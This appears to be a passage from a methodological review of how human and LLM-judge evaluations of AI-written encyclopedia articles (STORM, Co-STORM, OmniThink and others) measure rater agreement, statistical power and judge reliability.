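The same editor scored both articles on a subject, so the editor's severity cancels out in the comparison of STORM with oRAG, as does any effect of the subject that is the same for both articles. If an editor dislikes sport and takes a point off both articles about the football final, the gap between the two scores doesn't change.

An editor who misses a repeated paragraph in one article scores it too high, which changes the gap. Such lapses are as likely to favour oRAG as STORM, so their effects mostly cancel over 40 gaps. They still make the gaps more scattered, and a paired t-test divides the average gap by a measure of that scatter. Noise of this kind therefore tends to hide a real difference between systems, and a valid test limits how often it creates a false one.

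The published means and p-values are enough to work out roughly how precise the comparison was, assuming that the test used 40 pairs of scores:

| Criterion | STORM's lead in points | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 0.40 | −0.05 to 0.85 | 0.077 |
| Organisation | 0.75 | 0.24 to 1.26 | 0.005 |
| Relevance | 0.22 | −0.25 to 0.70 | 0.347 |
| Coverage | 0.42 | −0.06 to 0.91 | 0.084 |
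| Verifiability | −0.05 | −0.56 to 0.46 | 0.843 |

Each interval extends about half a point either side of the estimate. If STORM's true lead on a criterion were half a point, a study with this much scatter would produce a p-value under 0.05 only about half the time. If the editors' gaps for coverage had been a third less scattered, the same lead of 0.42 would have had a p-value of about 0.01.

Noise distorts the results that reach significance. A lead had to be at least half a point to be significant in this study, so if the true lead for organisation were 0.4, it could have reached significance only by being overestimated. STORM's lead for organisation is probably real but smaller than the measured 0.75.

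The subtraction also leaves some differences between editors in place. If Daniel likes articles with many short sections, and STORM writes more of them than oRAG does, Daniel will favour STORM on every subject. One group of ten editors might include several with that taste and another group none. Neither a low alpha nor a small p-value shows whether this happened, because an editor's consistent preference makes the gaps look steady. The same is true of design errors, such as always showing STORM's article second.

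### Testing STORM's claims

In their limitations section, Shao and colleagues write that STORM "significantly outperforms" the baselines in both automatic and human evaluation. In the human evaluation, only the difference in organisation is significant at the usual threshold of 0.05, and even interest and coverage miss it.

With five tests, a single significant result could also be due to chance. If the systems were equally good on every criterion and the tests were independent, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.01. The difference in organisation is still significant, with a p-value of 0.005.

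The evidence is weaker if the test treated all 40 gaps as independent. They are not independent, for the same reason that the 40 preferences are not. If the two editors' gaps had a correlation of only 0.2, a test that allowed for this would give a p-value of about 0.014, which is below 0.05 but above the corrected threshold. Shao and colleagues could settle this by averaging the two editors' gaps for each subject and testing the 20 averages.

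The abstract also claims that STORM's articles are broader in coverage, but the evidence for this is weaker, because the interval for the average lead runs from just below zero to almost one point. STORM probably does cover more, since it collects more sources, but the editors' scores alone do not establish this. They also do not establish that its articles are more interesting.

The study doesn't show that the systems were equal on verifiability. It found no significant difference (p = 0.843), but the interval runs from STORM being half a point worse to half a point better. A half-point difference would be larger than the coverage lead that the abstract reports as a finding.

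### Defending a ranking with Kendall's W

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Enhanced Defense Framework for Explainable Fake News Detection with LLM*, had lower alphas than Shao and colleagues and defended their results. Their system, G-Defense, judges whether a news claim is true and writes an explanation. Five English-speaking adults scored explanations for 30 claims from 1 to 5 on four criteria. Apart from Oracle, a reference system that was given the correct verdict before it wrote, G-Defense had the highest average on every criterion.

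| Criterion | Alpha | Alpha after normalising | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleadingness | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.79 |
| Informativeness | 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.66 |
| Soundness | 0.13 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Readability | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.64 |

Wang and colleagues argue that the raters used the scale differently but agreed about which methods were better. They normalised the scores to reduce the effect of scale use. This roughly doubled the three lowest alphas, to between 0.23 and 0.30, but barely changed the alpha for misleadingness. The increase supports part of their explanation, but most of the disagreement remains.

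Their main evidence is Kendall's W, which Zhao and colleagues also used for the experts' rankings of paintings. Each rater ranks the methods, and researchers add up the ranks that each method received. If the raters agree, the totals are far apart, because one method collects all the first places and another all the last. If they rank at random, the totals are nearly equal. With m raters and n methods, the formula is

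W = 12 × S / (m² × (n³ − n))

where S is the sum of the squared differences between each total and the average total.

W looks higher than a chance-corrected coefficient would because five raters who rank at random have an expected W of 0.2, not 0. With five raters, the average rank correlation between two raters is (5W − 1) / 4, so the reported values of 0.64 to 0.79 correspond to average correlations of 0.55 to 0.74. Those are respectable figures, and Wang and colleagues are right that they describe the ranking of methods better than alpha does.

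W could be high mainly because of two of the methods the raters ranked. The paper compares seven methods, including Oracle, which had an unfair advantage by design, and CofCED, an older system that joins sentences from news reports and came last for soundness and readability. Suppose all five raters put Oracle first and CofCED last, and ordered the other five methods at random. The totals for Oracle and CofCED would be 5 and 35, against an average of 20, so these two would contribute 450 to S. The other five would contribute about 50 in total. The largest possible S is 700, so W would be about 500/700, or 0.71.

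Three of the four reported values of W are lower than we would expect if the raters agreed only about the best and worst methods and had no common view of the rest. A W of 0.64 to 0.69 might therefore reflect only that limited agreement. The significance tests that Wang and colleagues report can't rule this out, because they reject only the hypothesis that the raters ranked everything at random.

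The raters may well have agreed about more than the two extremes, but we can't tell from W. The main claim is that G-Defense writes better explanations than its closest rival, L-Defense, an earlier system by the same group. To support that, Wang and colleagues could have reported how many of the five raters gave G-Defense the higher average, along with a paired test over the 30 claims.

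## How can a study get more dependable judgements?

Averaging scores from more editors gives a steadier result, but bringing STORM's organisation scores to a reliability of 0.8 would have taken about 15 editors per article. At half an hour each, they would have spent more than seven hours reading one article. Other remedies can take less time, and several work best for criteria that researchers can break into small questions.

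### Judging one clause at a time

In *LONGEVAL*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) tested whether raters agree more about small pieces of a text than about the whole. They first surveyed 162 papers on summaries of 150 words or more and found that 73% had no human evaluation of long summaries. Raters judged the whole summary in 37 of the remaining papers and smaller pieces, such as sentences, in only six.

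Krishna and colleagues then collected ratings of 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. The criterion was faithfulness, meaning that a summary states only what its source supports. Under one method, three raters scored each summary as a whole. Under the other, three raters marked each clause as faithful or not, and the summary's score was the percentage of faithful clauses. The table shows how far the raters' scores for the same summary typically differed, as a standard deviation on a 100-point scale:

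| Material | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical papers | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical papers, with long copied phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |

The drop from 18.5 to 6.8 is the most prominent result but also the least controlled. The whole-summary scores for the stories came from raters in an earlier study, so both the raters and the method changed. For the biomedical papers, Krishna and colleagues collected both kinds of judgement themselves, and the gain was smaller.

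A smaller spread between raters doesn't help if the summaries' scores bunch together by the same amount, because alpha would not change. That doesn't seem to have happened. Krishna and colleagues also correlated the human scores with automatic metrics. Bunching would not affect these correlations, and their uncertainty fell from 0.35 to 0.15 for the biomedical papers. Both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

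Judging an article clause by clause is slow. In a related test, raters took a median of 41 seconds per clause, and a clause is about ten words long. At that pace, each editor would need nearly three hours for the roughly 250 clauses in the 2,500-word Marram Point article. It would probably take longer, because the editor would have to consult thirty sources instead of one story.

Judging a random half of the clauses halves the work. The resulting ranking of the summaries had a rank correlation of 0.78 to 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses, so about nine in ten pairs of summaries kept their order. Some of this agreement is automatic, because the full set includes the half it is compared with. But the spread between raters grew by 30% to 40%.

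In that test, giving each rater a different random half produced more accurate scores than giving them all the same half. Researchers face the same choice with footnotes. Ruth and Daniel learn more about the article between them if they check different footnotes, but researchers can measure how well they agree if they check the same ones. A study can have both of them check some footnotes and split the rest between them.

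Krishna and colleagues also tried highlighting the source passages most likely to support each clause, much as STORM's editors saw snippets beside the article. Raters with highlights were no more accurate (92% against 93% without them) and no faster overall. Most of the raters who answered a questionnaire said they had needed to read the whole source.

### Grading single statements

A study can go further and take the statements out of their articles. Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) did this in *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*. They sampled statements from articles on the same 240 genes in Wikipedia and in WikiCrow, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse that writes Wikipedia-style articles about human genes. They shuffled the statements, gave the references a uniform format to hide their origin, and sent them to four expert researchers.

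The experts marked whether each statement had a citation and whether the cited source supported it. They had to work through the list in order, and Skarlinski and colleagues discarded any statement graded out of sequence, so nobody could pick out the easy ones. After they set aside statements that did not need a source or cited an inaccessible one, 340 of the 375 remained:

| Verdict | WikiCrow | Wikipedia |
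|---|---|---|
| Cited and supported | 83.0% | 61.5% |
| Cited but unsupported | 13.5% | 24.9% |
| No citation | 3.5% | 13.6% |

The experts earned $10 a statement, or $20 a statement if they graded more than 50 by a deadline, so the grading cost between $3,750 and $7,500. The whole STORM panel cost $500.

Only 40 statements went to more than one expert, and the experts agreed on 31 of them. If those 40 had the same mix of verdicts as the rest, chance agreement would be about 50% and kappa about 0.5. That is probably higher than the kappa for STORM's editors on verifiability, but with only 40 statements the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 0.75.

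The experts could also accept a statement missing from its source if it was common knowledge for a biology undergraduate. Bayer, who reviewed the study for the Signpost, considers this more lenient than Wikipedia's own rule. The allowance applied to both sets of articles, so it affects the percentages more than the comparison. A more basic limit is that checking sampled statements doesn't show what an article leaves out, so an article made up entirely of well-sourced trivia could score 100%.

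### Checklists

*Wiki Live Challenge* breaks Wikipedia's Good Article rules into 39 narrow criteria: 21 on writing, ten on neutrality and eight on coverage. Many are easy to check. Eleven of the writing criteria concern particular kinds of wording, such as puffery ("legendary", "iconic") or vague dates ("recently", "now"). STORM's editors complained about these same faults but had no neutrality scale on which to record them.

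An LLM judge compared each generated article with Wikipedia's article on the same subject and picked a winner on each criterion. To test the judge, PhD-level raters did the same for ten pairs of articles and gave a reason for each choice, producing 390 labels. The best of six judge models matched 83.6% of the labels and the worst matched 72.3%.

Those figures make the judges look more accurate than they are. Across the 11 systems in the main results, the generated articles won only about 29% of the criteria on average. If the raters favoured Wikipedia as often, a judge that always chose Wikipedia would have matched about 71% of their labels, and the best judge's kappa would be about 0.6. The paper gives no figure for agreement among the raters, so we can't tell how much better a judge could have done.

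The list also has an item about the phrase "survived by" in biographies. Neither of two articles about a lighthouse is likely to contain it, so a judge that must name a winner on that item can only guess or rely on a general impression. Two of the criteria for the opening section are nearly identical, so one fault there can count twice.

A checklist written for one subject avoids irrelevant items. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), raters with PhD-level training marked whether research reports satisfied each item on such lists. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.841 over 3,695 judgements, far above the 0.428 for whole-report preferences in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*. Each report had about 300 items, which would take a rater five hours at a minute each, not counting the time spent writing the items.

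Raters can agree on every item of a checklist that leaves out what matters most. When the lawyers in Yang and colleagues' study used checklists, they identified the stronger document only slightly more often than chance. In *DEER* (2025), splitting a rubric into many fine items weakened the correlation between LLM judges' scores and experts' ratings. The correlation rose above its original level once the judges also had expert guidance on what mattered for each subject.

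### Why interest and organisation resist splitting

An editor can decide whether a clause is faithful by reading the clause and its source, but has to read passages together to judge how well an article is organised. If A's article tells the story of the 1903 storm twice, both accounts may be clear, accurate and properly cited, and an editor will notice the repetition only by reading both.

Some parts of organisation make good checklist items, such as whether a passage repeats an earlier one or a heading matches its section. But editors would still have to decide how much a repeated passage about a storm matters compared with a misleading heading, which is where Ruth and Daniel differed. Fixed weights would make their totals agree by replacing their opinions with the researchers'.

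Interest is harder still, because it depends on what the reader already knows and on how the article develops. If raters scored articles against a list of lively features, an article would gain points for containing anecdotes, whether or not anyone enjoyed them. Krishna and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to coherence or to the selection of important material.

A compromise is to have raters read the whole text but answer narrower questions. In *ReportLogic* (2026), three raters compared pairs of long reports on several aspects of their logic before giving an overall preference. Annotation cost about $28 per instance. For judging how interesting an article is, it is probably better to accept that tastes vary and recruit more editors.

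### Training, and when to discuss

Before the main scoring, researchers can have all the editors score the same few practice articles and then compare their scores. James reports that novice raters become more consistent with structured feedback, well-chosen examples and repeated practice. Experienced editors presumably have less to gain, but they still need to agree on how to score problems such as an invented connection between two facts under a particular rubric. Three practice articles and an hour's discussion would take each editor about two and a half hours. Ten editors would spend 25 hours in total, more than half the time STORM's editors would have needed for their scoring at the same pace.

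Too much training can bias experts' judgements. James warns that a homogeneous group of experts may agree well while reinforcing shared biases. If the researchers who built a system also run the training, they may pass on their own idea of a good article.

Discussion after scoring, by contrast, replaces the editors' separate opinions with a shared one. Suppose Ruth gives an article 5 for organisation, Daniel gives it 3, and they talk and settle on 4. They now agree perfectly, but only because they discussed the score, and the more persuasive editor may have had most of the influence. The study has lost its evidence of how another pair of editors might have scored the article.

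This matters less when a question has a right answer. If Daniel shows Ruth that a footnote leads to a page of tide tables, she should change her verdict. In *DRBench Pro*, a third rater settled the disagreements, but the researchers calculated kappa from the original labels. A study of editors' scores should also use the original scores for its main analysis.

### Leaving out the disagreements

Some researchers remove items on which raters differ. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Agentic Newswriting via Journalistic Workflows*, took 100 news events, each with one article by a journalist and two by language models, which made 300 pairs. Two raters chose the better article in each pair without knowing who had written it. The researchers dropped the 17 pairs on which the raters chose differently or either called a tie. They describe these pairs as ties in the main text and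 explain only in the appendix that disagreements are included.

They used the remaining 283 pairs to test GPT-4 as a judge. It matched the raters' choice 53% of the time when it gave a single verdict, and 72% when it first compared the articles on six qualities. Dropping the 17 pairs made little difference, since giving the judge half credit on each would have lowered the 72% to about 71%.

The effect is small because the raters rarely disagreed. They chose the same winner in 94% of pairs, whereas experts comparing long reports often agree on 55% to 70%. Chien and colleagues don't explain the high agreement. The articles may have differed in some obvious way, such as length, that both raters used to judge them.

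With more typical raters, dropping the pairs they disagree on would distort the results, because the pairs that remain are the easy ones. Suppose two raters agree on 71% of pairs, and a judge matches them on 80% of those but can only guess on the rest. The judge would score 80% if researchers dropped the divided pairs and about 71% if they kept them and gave half credit for each.

Dropping the subjects on which editors disagree distorts comparisons between systems in the same way. STORM won 65% of the editors' choices. If both editors chose STORM on ten subjects, both chose oRAG on four and they split on six, dropping the split subjects would raise STORM's share to 71%. A sign test can leave out split subjects because they favour neither system, but a percentage meant to show the size of the lead must include them.

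### How many ratings are enough?

Call one editor's scores for both articles on a subject a pair rating. The STORM study had 40 of them. The number needed depends on the smallest lead worth detecting and on how much the gap between the two scores varies:

number of pair ratings = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation of the gaps / lead)²

To detect a lead of 0.4 points, researchers would need about 110 independent pair ratings, calculated as 7.84 × (1.5 / 0.4)². The 1.5 is the approximate standard deviation implied by STORM's published p-values. The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 corresponds to a significance threshold of 0.05 and 0.84 to an 80% chance, or power, of passing that threshold if the lead is real.

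| True lead, in points | Pair ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 280 |
| 0.4 | 110 |
| 0.5 | 70 |
| 0.75 | 31 |
| 1 | 18 |

A study with only 40 ratings has about a 40% chance of detecting a lead of 0.4, roughly the lead the editors gave STORM for interest and coverage. At an hour per pair, 110 ratings would take 110 hours and cost about $1,400 at STORM's rate of pay or $3,400 at the rate Hwang and colleagues paid.

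Larger studies have the same problem. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) simulated a common design, in which three crowdworkers rate each of 100 items. Under typical conditions, this design could reliably detect only differences of at least a fifth of the scale, or 1.2 points on a scale from 1 to 7. *The statistical advantage of automatic NLG metrics at the system level* (2021) calculates that even an ideal rater would have to make many judgements to separate two systems of similar quality.

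The figure of 110 also assumes independent ratings, so a real study, in which editors and subjects recur, needs more.

### Crossed designs and mixed-effects models

In a crossed design, each editor shares subjects with several others. If the design is fully crossed, every editor judges every subject. With ten editors and 20 subjects, that would take 200 pair ratings and 20 hours of reading per editor, which few volunteers would accept. A smaller version keeps two editors per subject but changes the partners. Ten editors make 45 possible pairs, so each of the 20 subjects can have a different pair, with four subjects per editor. Because Ruth has four different partners, the researchers can tell whether her articles were poor or she was strict.

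A mixed-effects model uses this overlap to estimate several sources of variation at once. For the gaps between STORM's scores and oRAG's, it could be

gap = average lead + editor's leaning + subject's leaning + remainder

The average lead is a fixed effect, a single number that the researchers want to know. The leanings are random effects, which the model treats as draws from a larger population of editors and subjects. Daniel's taste for short sections would be part of his leaning. If the web has unusually good material on typhoons, both editors' gaps for that subject may shift in the same direction.

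Suppose the total variance of the gaps, 1.5² or 2.25, consists of 0.25 from editors, 0.5 from subjects and 1.5 from everything else. (These shares are invented, since nobody has published them for STORM.) The variance of the average lead is each part divided by the number of editors, subjects and ratings respectively. The standard error is its square root, and a study can detect a lead of about 2.8 standard errors with 80% power:

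| Editors | Subjects | Pair ratings | Standard error | Detectable lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 40 | 0.30 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 100 | 200 | 0.19 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 100 | 200 | 0.13 | 0.37 |

The last two designs need the same amount of reading, but the one with 50 editors is clearly better. With only ten editors, the standard error cannot fall below 0.16 however many articles they read, because the term 0.25/10 depends only on the number of editors. Such a study could not reliably detect a lead of 0.4. In Steen and Markert's simulations, power also dropped sharply when only a few people did all the judging, even with the same total number of judgements.

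Many published models are simpler. *ScholarEval* (2025) uses one because each expert rated several research ideas and some experts may score consistently higher than others. *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses* (2026) includes terms for the case and the rater, and a further version adds word count to check whether longer answers simply scored higher. A term for each rater's general severity accounts for strict and generous raters, but not for raters who lean towards one system. When every rater scores both systems, that leaning matters more than severity. But estimating it takes a good number of editors, and ten may be too few.

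A related model handles the uneven steps of a rating scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) uses many-facet Rasch measurement, in which

log of the odds of the higher of two neighbouring scores = quality − rater's severity − criterion's severity − threshold

Each step on the scale has its own threshold, so the step from 3 to 4 can differ in size from the step from 4 to 5. Suppose an article's quality is 1, and the criterion's severity and the threshold between 4 and 5 are both 0. If Daniel's severity is 0.5 and Ruth's is −0.5, he chooses 5 over 4 with probability 62% and she does so with probability 82%.

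### What a study should report

Much of this costs nothing except space in an appendix. *The Human Evaluation Datasheet 1.0* (2021) is a template with fields for the number and kind of evaluators, whether they received payment, and the statistical power of the sample. According to a survey cited in *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), only 23% of papers on text generation reported a statistical analysis of their human evaluation, and 13% stated their hypotheses. For a study with expert editors, a reader would need at least the following:

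| Item | What readers can learn from it |
|---|---|
| The main criterion and the planned number of ratings, fixed in advance | Whether a significant result is one of several attempts |
| How the editors were recruited and trained, and who judged which articles | Whether another panel might differ |
| Whether system names were hidden and the order randomised | Whether expectations could have affected the scores |
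| The number of scores at each point of the scale | Whether the articles were alike or the editors avoided the extremes |
| The agreement coefficient, its distance or version, and an interval, from scores given before any discussion | How far to trust single scores |
| All ties, disagreements and exclusions | Whether the hard cases are missing |
| The lead on each criterion with an interval that allows for repeated editors and subjects | How large the difference could be |

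Individual scores, with a code in place of each editor's name, are the most useful thing a study can publish, because readers can calculate most of the other results from them. Krishna and colleagues found that only two of 44 papers had released such data, and some of the other researchers they wrote to said they no longer had access to theirs. Skarlinski and colleagues published every verdict on the WikiCrow statements. For STORM, the complete file would contain 400 scores.

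## Can other readers or language models stand in for the editors?

Shao and colleagues had to find willing editors first, then paid ten of them $500 to judge 40 articles. Researchers who tested four later systems against a version of STORM used other raters: a system's own users, volunteers with degrees, computer scientists and doctoral-level experts. They also had an LLM judge score the texts in all four cases.

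### Users, volunteers and scientists

Jiang, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Into the Unknown Unknowns*, tested Co-STORM, which lets a user watch several language-model agents discuss a subject, join in, and ask for a report at the end. Twenty volunteers each looked up two subjects in the same field, one with Co-STORM and the other with either Google or a chatbot that searches the web, and scored each session from 1 to 5. Co-STORM beat the chatbot by 4.22 to 3.11 for breadth and by 3.78 to 2.78 for serendipity (finding useful things the user had not thought to look for). Seven of the nine volunteers who compared Co-STORM with the chatbot preferred Co-STORM overall.

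Users are the right people to ask whether a tool helped them, but these users knew which system they were using. People new to a subject also can't easily tell what a report leaves out or whether it has invented a connection between two facts, which are the faults STORM's editors caught. Each person rated a session that nobody else took part in, so agreement between raters can't be measured.

*OmniThink* (Xi, Yin and colleagues, 2025) came closer to the STORM design. Its system alternates between searching and revising its notes before it writes. Fifteen volunteers, all with degrees, compared the system's articles with Co-STORM's on 20 subjects and scored both for relevance, breadth, depth and novelty. They rated about 30% of the articles equal to Co-STORM's. Xi and colleagues suggest that people find it harder to see differences as models improve. Careless reading would also produce ties.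 If the volunteers agreed on which pairs were equal, the articles probably were alike, but the study gives no agreement figure.

Ji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ConvergeWriter*, tested a system that collects its documents first and then builds the outline from groups of related ones. Eight researchers with computer science backgrounds compared 32 pairs of articles without knowing which system had written them, and chose A, B or a tie on each of the same four criteria. The topics came from a collection that covers 24 fields, including economics, so the researchers were often lay readers. Their ratings were used to test an LLM judge, and Ji and colleagues report how often the judge agreed with the researchers but not how often the researchers agreed with one another.

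Ye, Xie and colleagues (2026) had the same purpose in *Deep-Reporter*, which presents a system that writes reports combining text with images. Three doctoral-level experts scored 30 reports from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and the researchers correlated the average of the three scores with an LLM judge's score. The report topics span nine fields, from finance to religion, so the experts probably judged many reports outside their own specialities.

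STORM's alphas of 0.22 to 0.39 look poor, but Shao and colleagues did publish them. There is no reason to think the later panels agreed any better.

### Trained writers and general readers

None of these studies had editors and other people judge the same articles, so they can't show how replacing editors with other people changes the ratings. The best evidence comes from a study of literary writing. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes and 516 college-educated general readers from a crowdsourcing site. The writers and three language models each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of well-known authors, such as Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The writers and general readers then saw unlabelled pairs of passages, one by a human and one by a model,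 in random order, and chose the better written.

In one part of the study, the models worked only from instructions and sample passages. In another, the researchers first fine-tuned a model (trained it further) on one author's complete works.

| Machine-written text | Readers | Chose the machine's passage | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| From instructions and samples | Trained writers | 27% | 0.41 |
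| From instructions and samples | General readers | 57% | 0.08 |
| From a fine-tuned model | Trained writers | 58% | 0.67 |
| From a fine-tuned model | General readers | 70% | 0.12 |

(Chakrabarty and colleagues publish the lower two percentages. The upper two follow from their odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, converted in the way that reproduces the published pair. They describe the trained writers' preference for human text as six- to eight-fold, but it amounts to a little under three choices to one.)

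Before fine-tuning, the general readers and the trained readers preferred opposite things. The general readers hardly agreed with one another, but their average verdict was nearly as reliable as the trained readers' because each pair had 19 general readers and only three trained ones. By the Spearman–Brown formula, an average over 19 readers with a kappa of 0.08 has a reliability of about 0.62, and an average over three with a kappa of 0.41 has about 0.68. The low agreement is therefore not a good reason to dismiss the general readers' verdict as noise. Recruiting more of them would have measured more precisely what general readers like.

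The trained writers seem to have noticed things that the others missed or didn't mind. A program that detects machine-written text flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. The more strongly the program marked a passage as machine-written, the less often trained writers chose it, and clichés accounted for about a sixth of this effect. General readers did not penalise such passages. STORM's editors, who complained most often about tone, seem to have noticed the same kinds of things as the trained writers.

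The higher kappa doesn't prove that the trained writers were right. They had been through similar programmes, which could teach a shared taste as well as shared skill. They had also written the human passages, and although nobody judged their own work, they may have recognised a familiar style. For a publisher who wants to know what will sell, general readers may be a better guide.

An encyclopedia is a somewhat different case, because its editors also write its rules. People who know the ban on original research should judge whether an article breaks it, but readers should judge whether the article is interesting or easy to follow, since experienced editors may be poor judges of what confuses a newcomer. We can't tell from the study of literary passages how much editors and readers would differ on articles, because the passages were about a fifth as long as a typical Wikipedia-style article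 and had no sources to check.

### STORM's automatic scores beside the editors' scores

Shao and colleagues had an LLM judge score articles on 100 subjects, including the editors' 20. The judge was Prometheus, an open model with 13 billion parameters, trained to grade text against a written rubric. It scored the articles on four of the editors' five criteria, using the original five-point scale.

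| Criterion | oRAG, judge's score out of 5 | STORM, judge's score out of 5 | STORM's lead, judge | STORM's lead, editors (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interest | 3.90 | 3.99 | 0.09, significant | 0.40, not significant |
| Organisation | 4.79 | 4.82 | 0.03, not significant | 0.75, significant |
| Relevance | 4.09 | 4.45 | 0.36, significant | 0.22, not significant |
| Coverage | 4.70 | 4.88 | 0.18, significant | 0.42, not significant |

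The judge and the editors both put STORM ahead on all four criteria, so a researcher who only wanted to know which system was better would have got the same answer from either. But the editors gave STORM its largest lead for organisation and its smallest for relevance, while the judge did the reverse.

Some of the difference comes from the design. An average over 100 subjects is more precise than one over 20, so even the judge's small leads can be significant. A significant lead of 0.09 means that the judge would probably favour STORM on other subjects too, but readers may not notice so small a difference.

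The judge could also take in only 2,000 words, while articles could run to about 3,000, so the researchers shortened the longer ones by repeatedly cutting text from whichever section was shortest. This procedure removes short sections first, and editors complained about articles with too many headings, so for some articles the judge scored a tidier version than the editors read.

Trimming can't be the whole explanation, though, because the judge gave nearly everything a high score for organisation. GPT-4 writing without sources got 4.60. A version of STORM without its outline stage got 4.87, the highest score of the five systems. Shao and colleagues write that removing the outline made every measure worse, but organisation is an exception. If planning an article makes no visible difference to its score, the score is not much use for measuring organisation.

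The score levels are also roughly comparable, because the editors' scale reused the judge's descriptions, with the judge's 4 and 5 becoming 5 and 7. The judge's 4.79 for oRAG's organisation would be about 6.6 on the editors' scale, close to "excellently organized", but the editors gave it 3.25, close to "a basic structure is present but not consistently followed". The judge's converted scores were nearly three points higher than the editors' for coverage, but only about one point higher for interest. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may overrate machine-written text.

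The result for relevance is the most worrying, because the judge gave STORM its biggest lead on that criterion even though the editors' second most frequent complaint was that STORM joined unrelated facts. The judge had only the article, so a sentence linking American opinion polls to a typhoon could look relevant to it when no source had made the link.

### Do newer judges do better?

Prometheus is a small model from 2023, so it is a weak test of what LLM judges can do now. But some of the same problems appear with its successors.

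Xi and colleagues used a newer version, Prometheus 2, to score OmniThink's articles against Co-STORM's. Prometheus 2 scored OmniThink's 11% higher for novelty and 1% higher for breadth, while the 15 volunteers scored them 11% higher for breadth and only marginally higher for novelty. As with STORM, the model's scores and the human scores favoured the same system but differed on its strengths. Xi and colleagues conclude that automatic evaluation may not yet match human judgement.

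The two studies also conflict. Both used a version of Prometheus to score oRAG and RAG, a simpler system that lacks oRAG's second, outline-guided search. For relevance, oRAG beat RAG by 4.09 to 3.05 in Shao and colleagues' study, but RAG beat oRAG by 4.65 to 2.38 in Xi and colleagues'. The studies also differed in their subjects and in the model that wrote the articles, so the reversal may not be due to the judge. Human scores for both systems would help settle this, but no person scored RAG's articles in either study.

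The judge was at least consistent with itself. When Xi and colleagues ran it three times, its scores typically varied by about 0.1 of a point or less. That consistency doesn't show whether different raters would agree, just as asking one editor for her opinion three times wouldn't show whether another editor shares it.

Ji and colleagues did something more useful and had two different models score the same articles on the same 60 subjects. One was Qwen3-32B, which had also written the articles, and the other was DeepSeek-v4-flash. Their average scores over four criteria put ConvergeWriter first and differed only in the order of second and third place. Their scores for novelty were much further apart:

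| System | Novelty, Qwen3-32B | Novelty, DeepSeek-v4-flash |
|---|---|---|
| ConvergeWriter | 4.58 | 3.00 |
| OmniThink | 4.13 | 2.60 |
| Two-stage RAG | 4.08 | 2.20 |
| STORM | 3.85 | 2.63 |
| Direct RAG | 3.72 | 2.70 |

Below first place, DeepSeek almost reverses Qwen's order, and its scores are all at least a full point lower. Qwen may have scored its own prose generously, or DeepSeek may score more strictly. A study that used only one of these judges would have reported a confident ranking for novelty, with no sign that another model's ranking differed.

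Ji and colleagues also compared Qwen's scores with the choices of their eight researchers across 32 pairs of articles and four criteria, or 128 comparisons. They excluded the 57 comparisons in which Qwen gave both articles the same score, which left only ten of the 32 pairs for relevance. In 69% of the remaining 71 comparisons, Qwen gave the higher score to the article the researchers preferred, with a kappa of 0.42. Counting each tie as half a match would have lowered the rate to about 61%.

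LLM judges do much better when the difference between texts is large and visible. In a separate experiment, Xi and colleagues had GPT-4o write 500-word articles that contained 20, 30, 40 or 50 distinct facts. Three volunteers and three language models gave each version a preference score. All three models ranked the four versions in the same order as the volunteers, with versions that had more facts always scoring higher. The articles in a study like STORM's differ in subtler ways, and in several ways at once.

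Deep-Reporter, the most recent of the four studies, reduces the effect of a judge's generosity by scoring reports in pairs. Ye and colleagues have a judge score each generated report and an expert-edited reference report, then count how often the generated one scores at least as high. If the judge is generous to everything, both scores rise and the comparison is unaffected, just as an editor's severity cancels out when the same editor scores STORM and oRAG. A preference for a certain style doesn't cancel out, which may matter because GPT-4.1 wrote the first drafts of the reference reports.

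The comparison with the three experts uses a Pearson correlation, which ignores any constant difference in severity. Ye and colleagues first converted the experts' five-point scores to a ten-point scale, which doesn't affect the correlation. Thirty reports are also too few for a precise estimate. If the correlation were 0.6, its 95% interval would run from about 0.3 to 0.8, a range that includes both poor and rather good substitutes for the experts.

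### What it means to match raters who disagree

Reports on LLM judges usually give the percentage of cases in which the judge agreed with a person. Readers can't interpret that percentage without knowing how often two people agree with each other, and they need other information too.

Suppose any two editors choose the same article in 68% of pairs of articles. This could happen in two different ways. In every pair, four in five editors might prefer the same article, so that two editors agree on the popular choice 64% of the time and on the other article 4% of the time. Or all editors might agree on 36% of the pairs and split evenly on the rest, where two of them would agree half the time.

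| Pattern of opinion | Two editors agree | Best possible judge matches one editor |
|---|---|---|
| Four in five prefer the same article, on every pair | 68% | 80% |
| Unanimous on 36% of pairs, evenly split on the others | 68% | 68% |

A judge that matches editors 68% of the time is as good as any judge could be in the second case, but well short of that in the first. A study with two editors per pair can't distinguish the cases, because it takes several editors rating the same pair to show whether opinion is split evenly or leans one way.

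A judge can also agree with experts fairly often for bad reasons. In Xu and colleagues' study of short answers, a program that always picked the longer answer would have matched the experts 68% of the time. In *Wiki Live Challenge*, a judge that always favoured Wikipedia would probably have matched most of the labels too. If editors and a judge share a bias towards length, their agreement will look like evidence that both can recognise quality.

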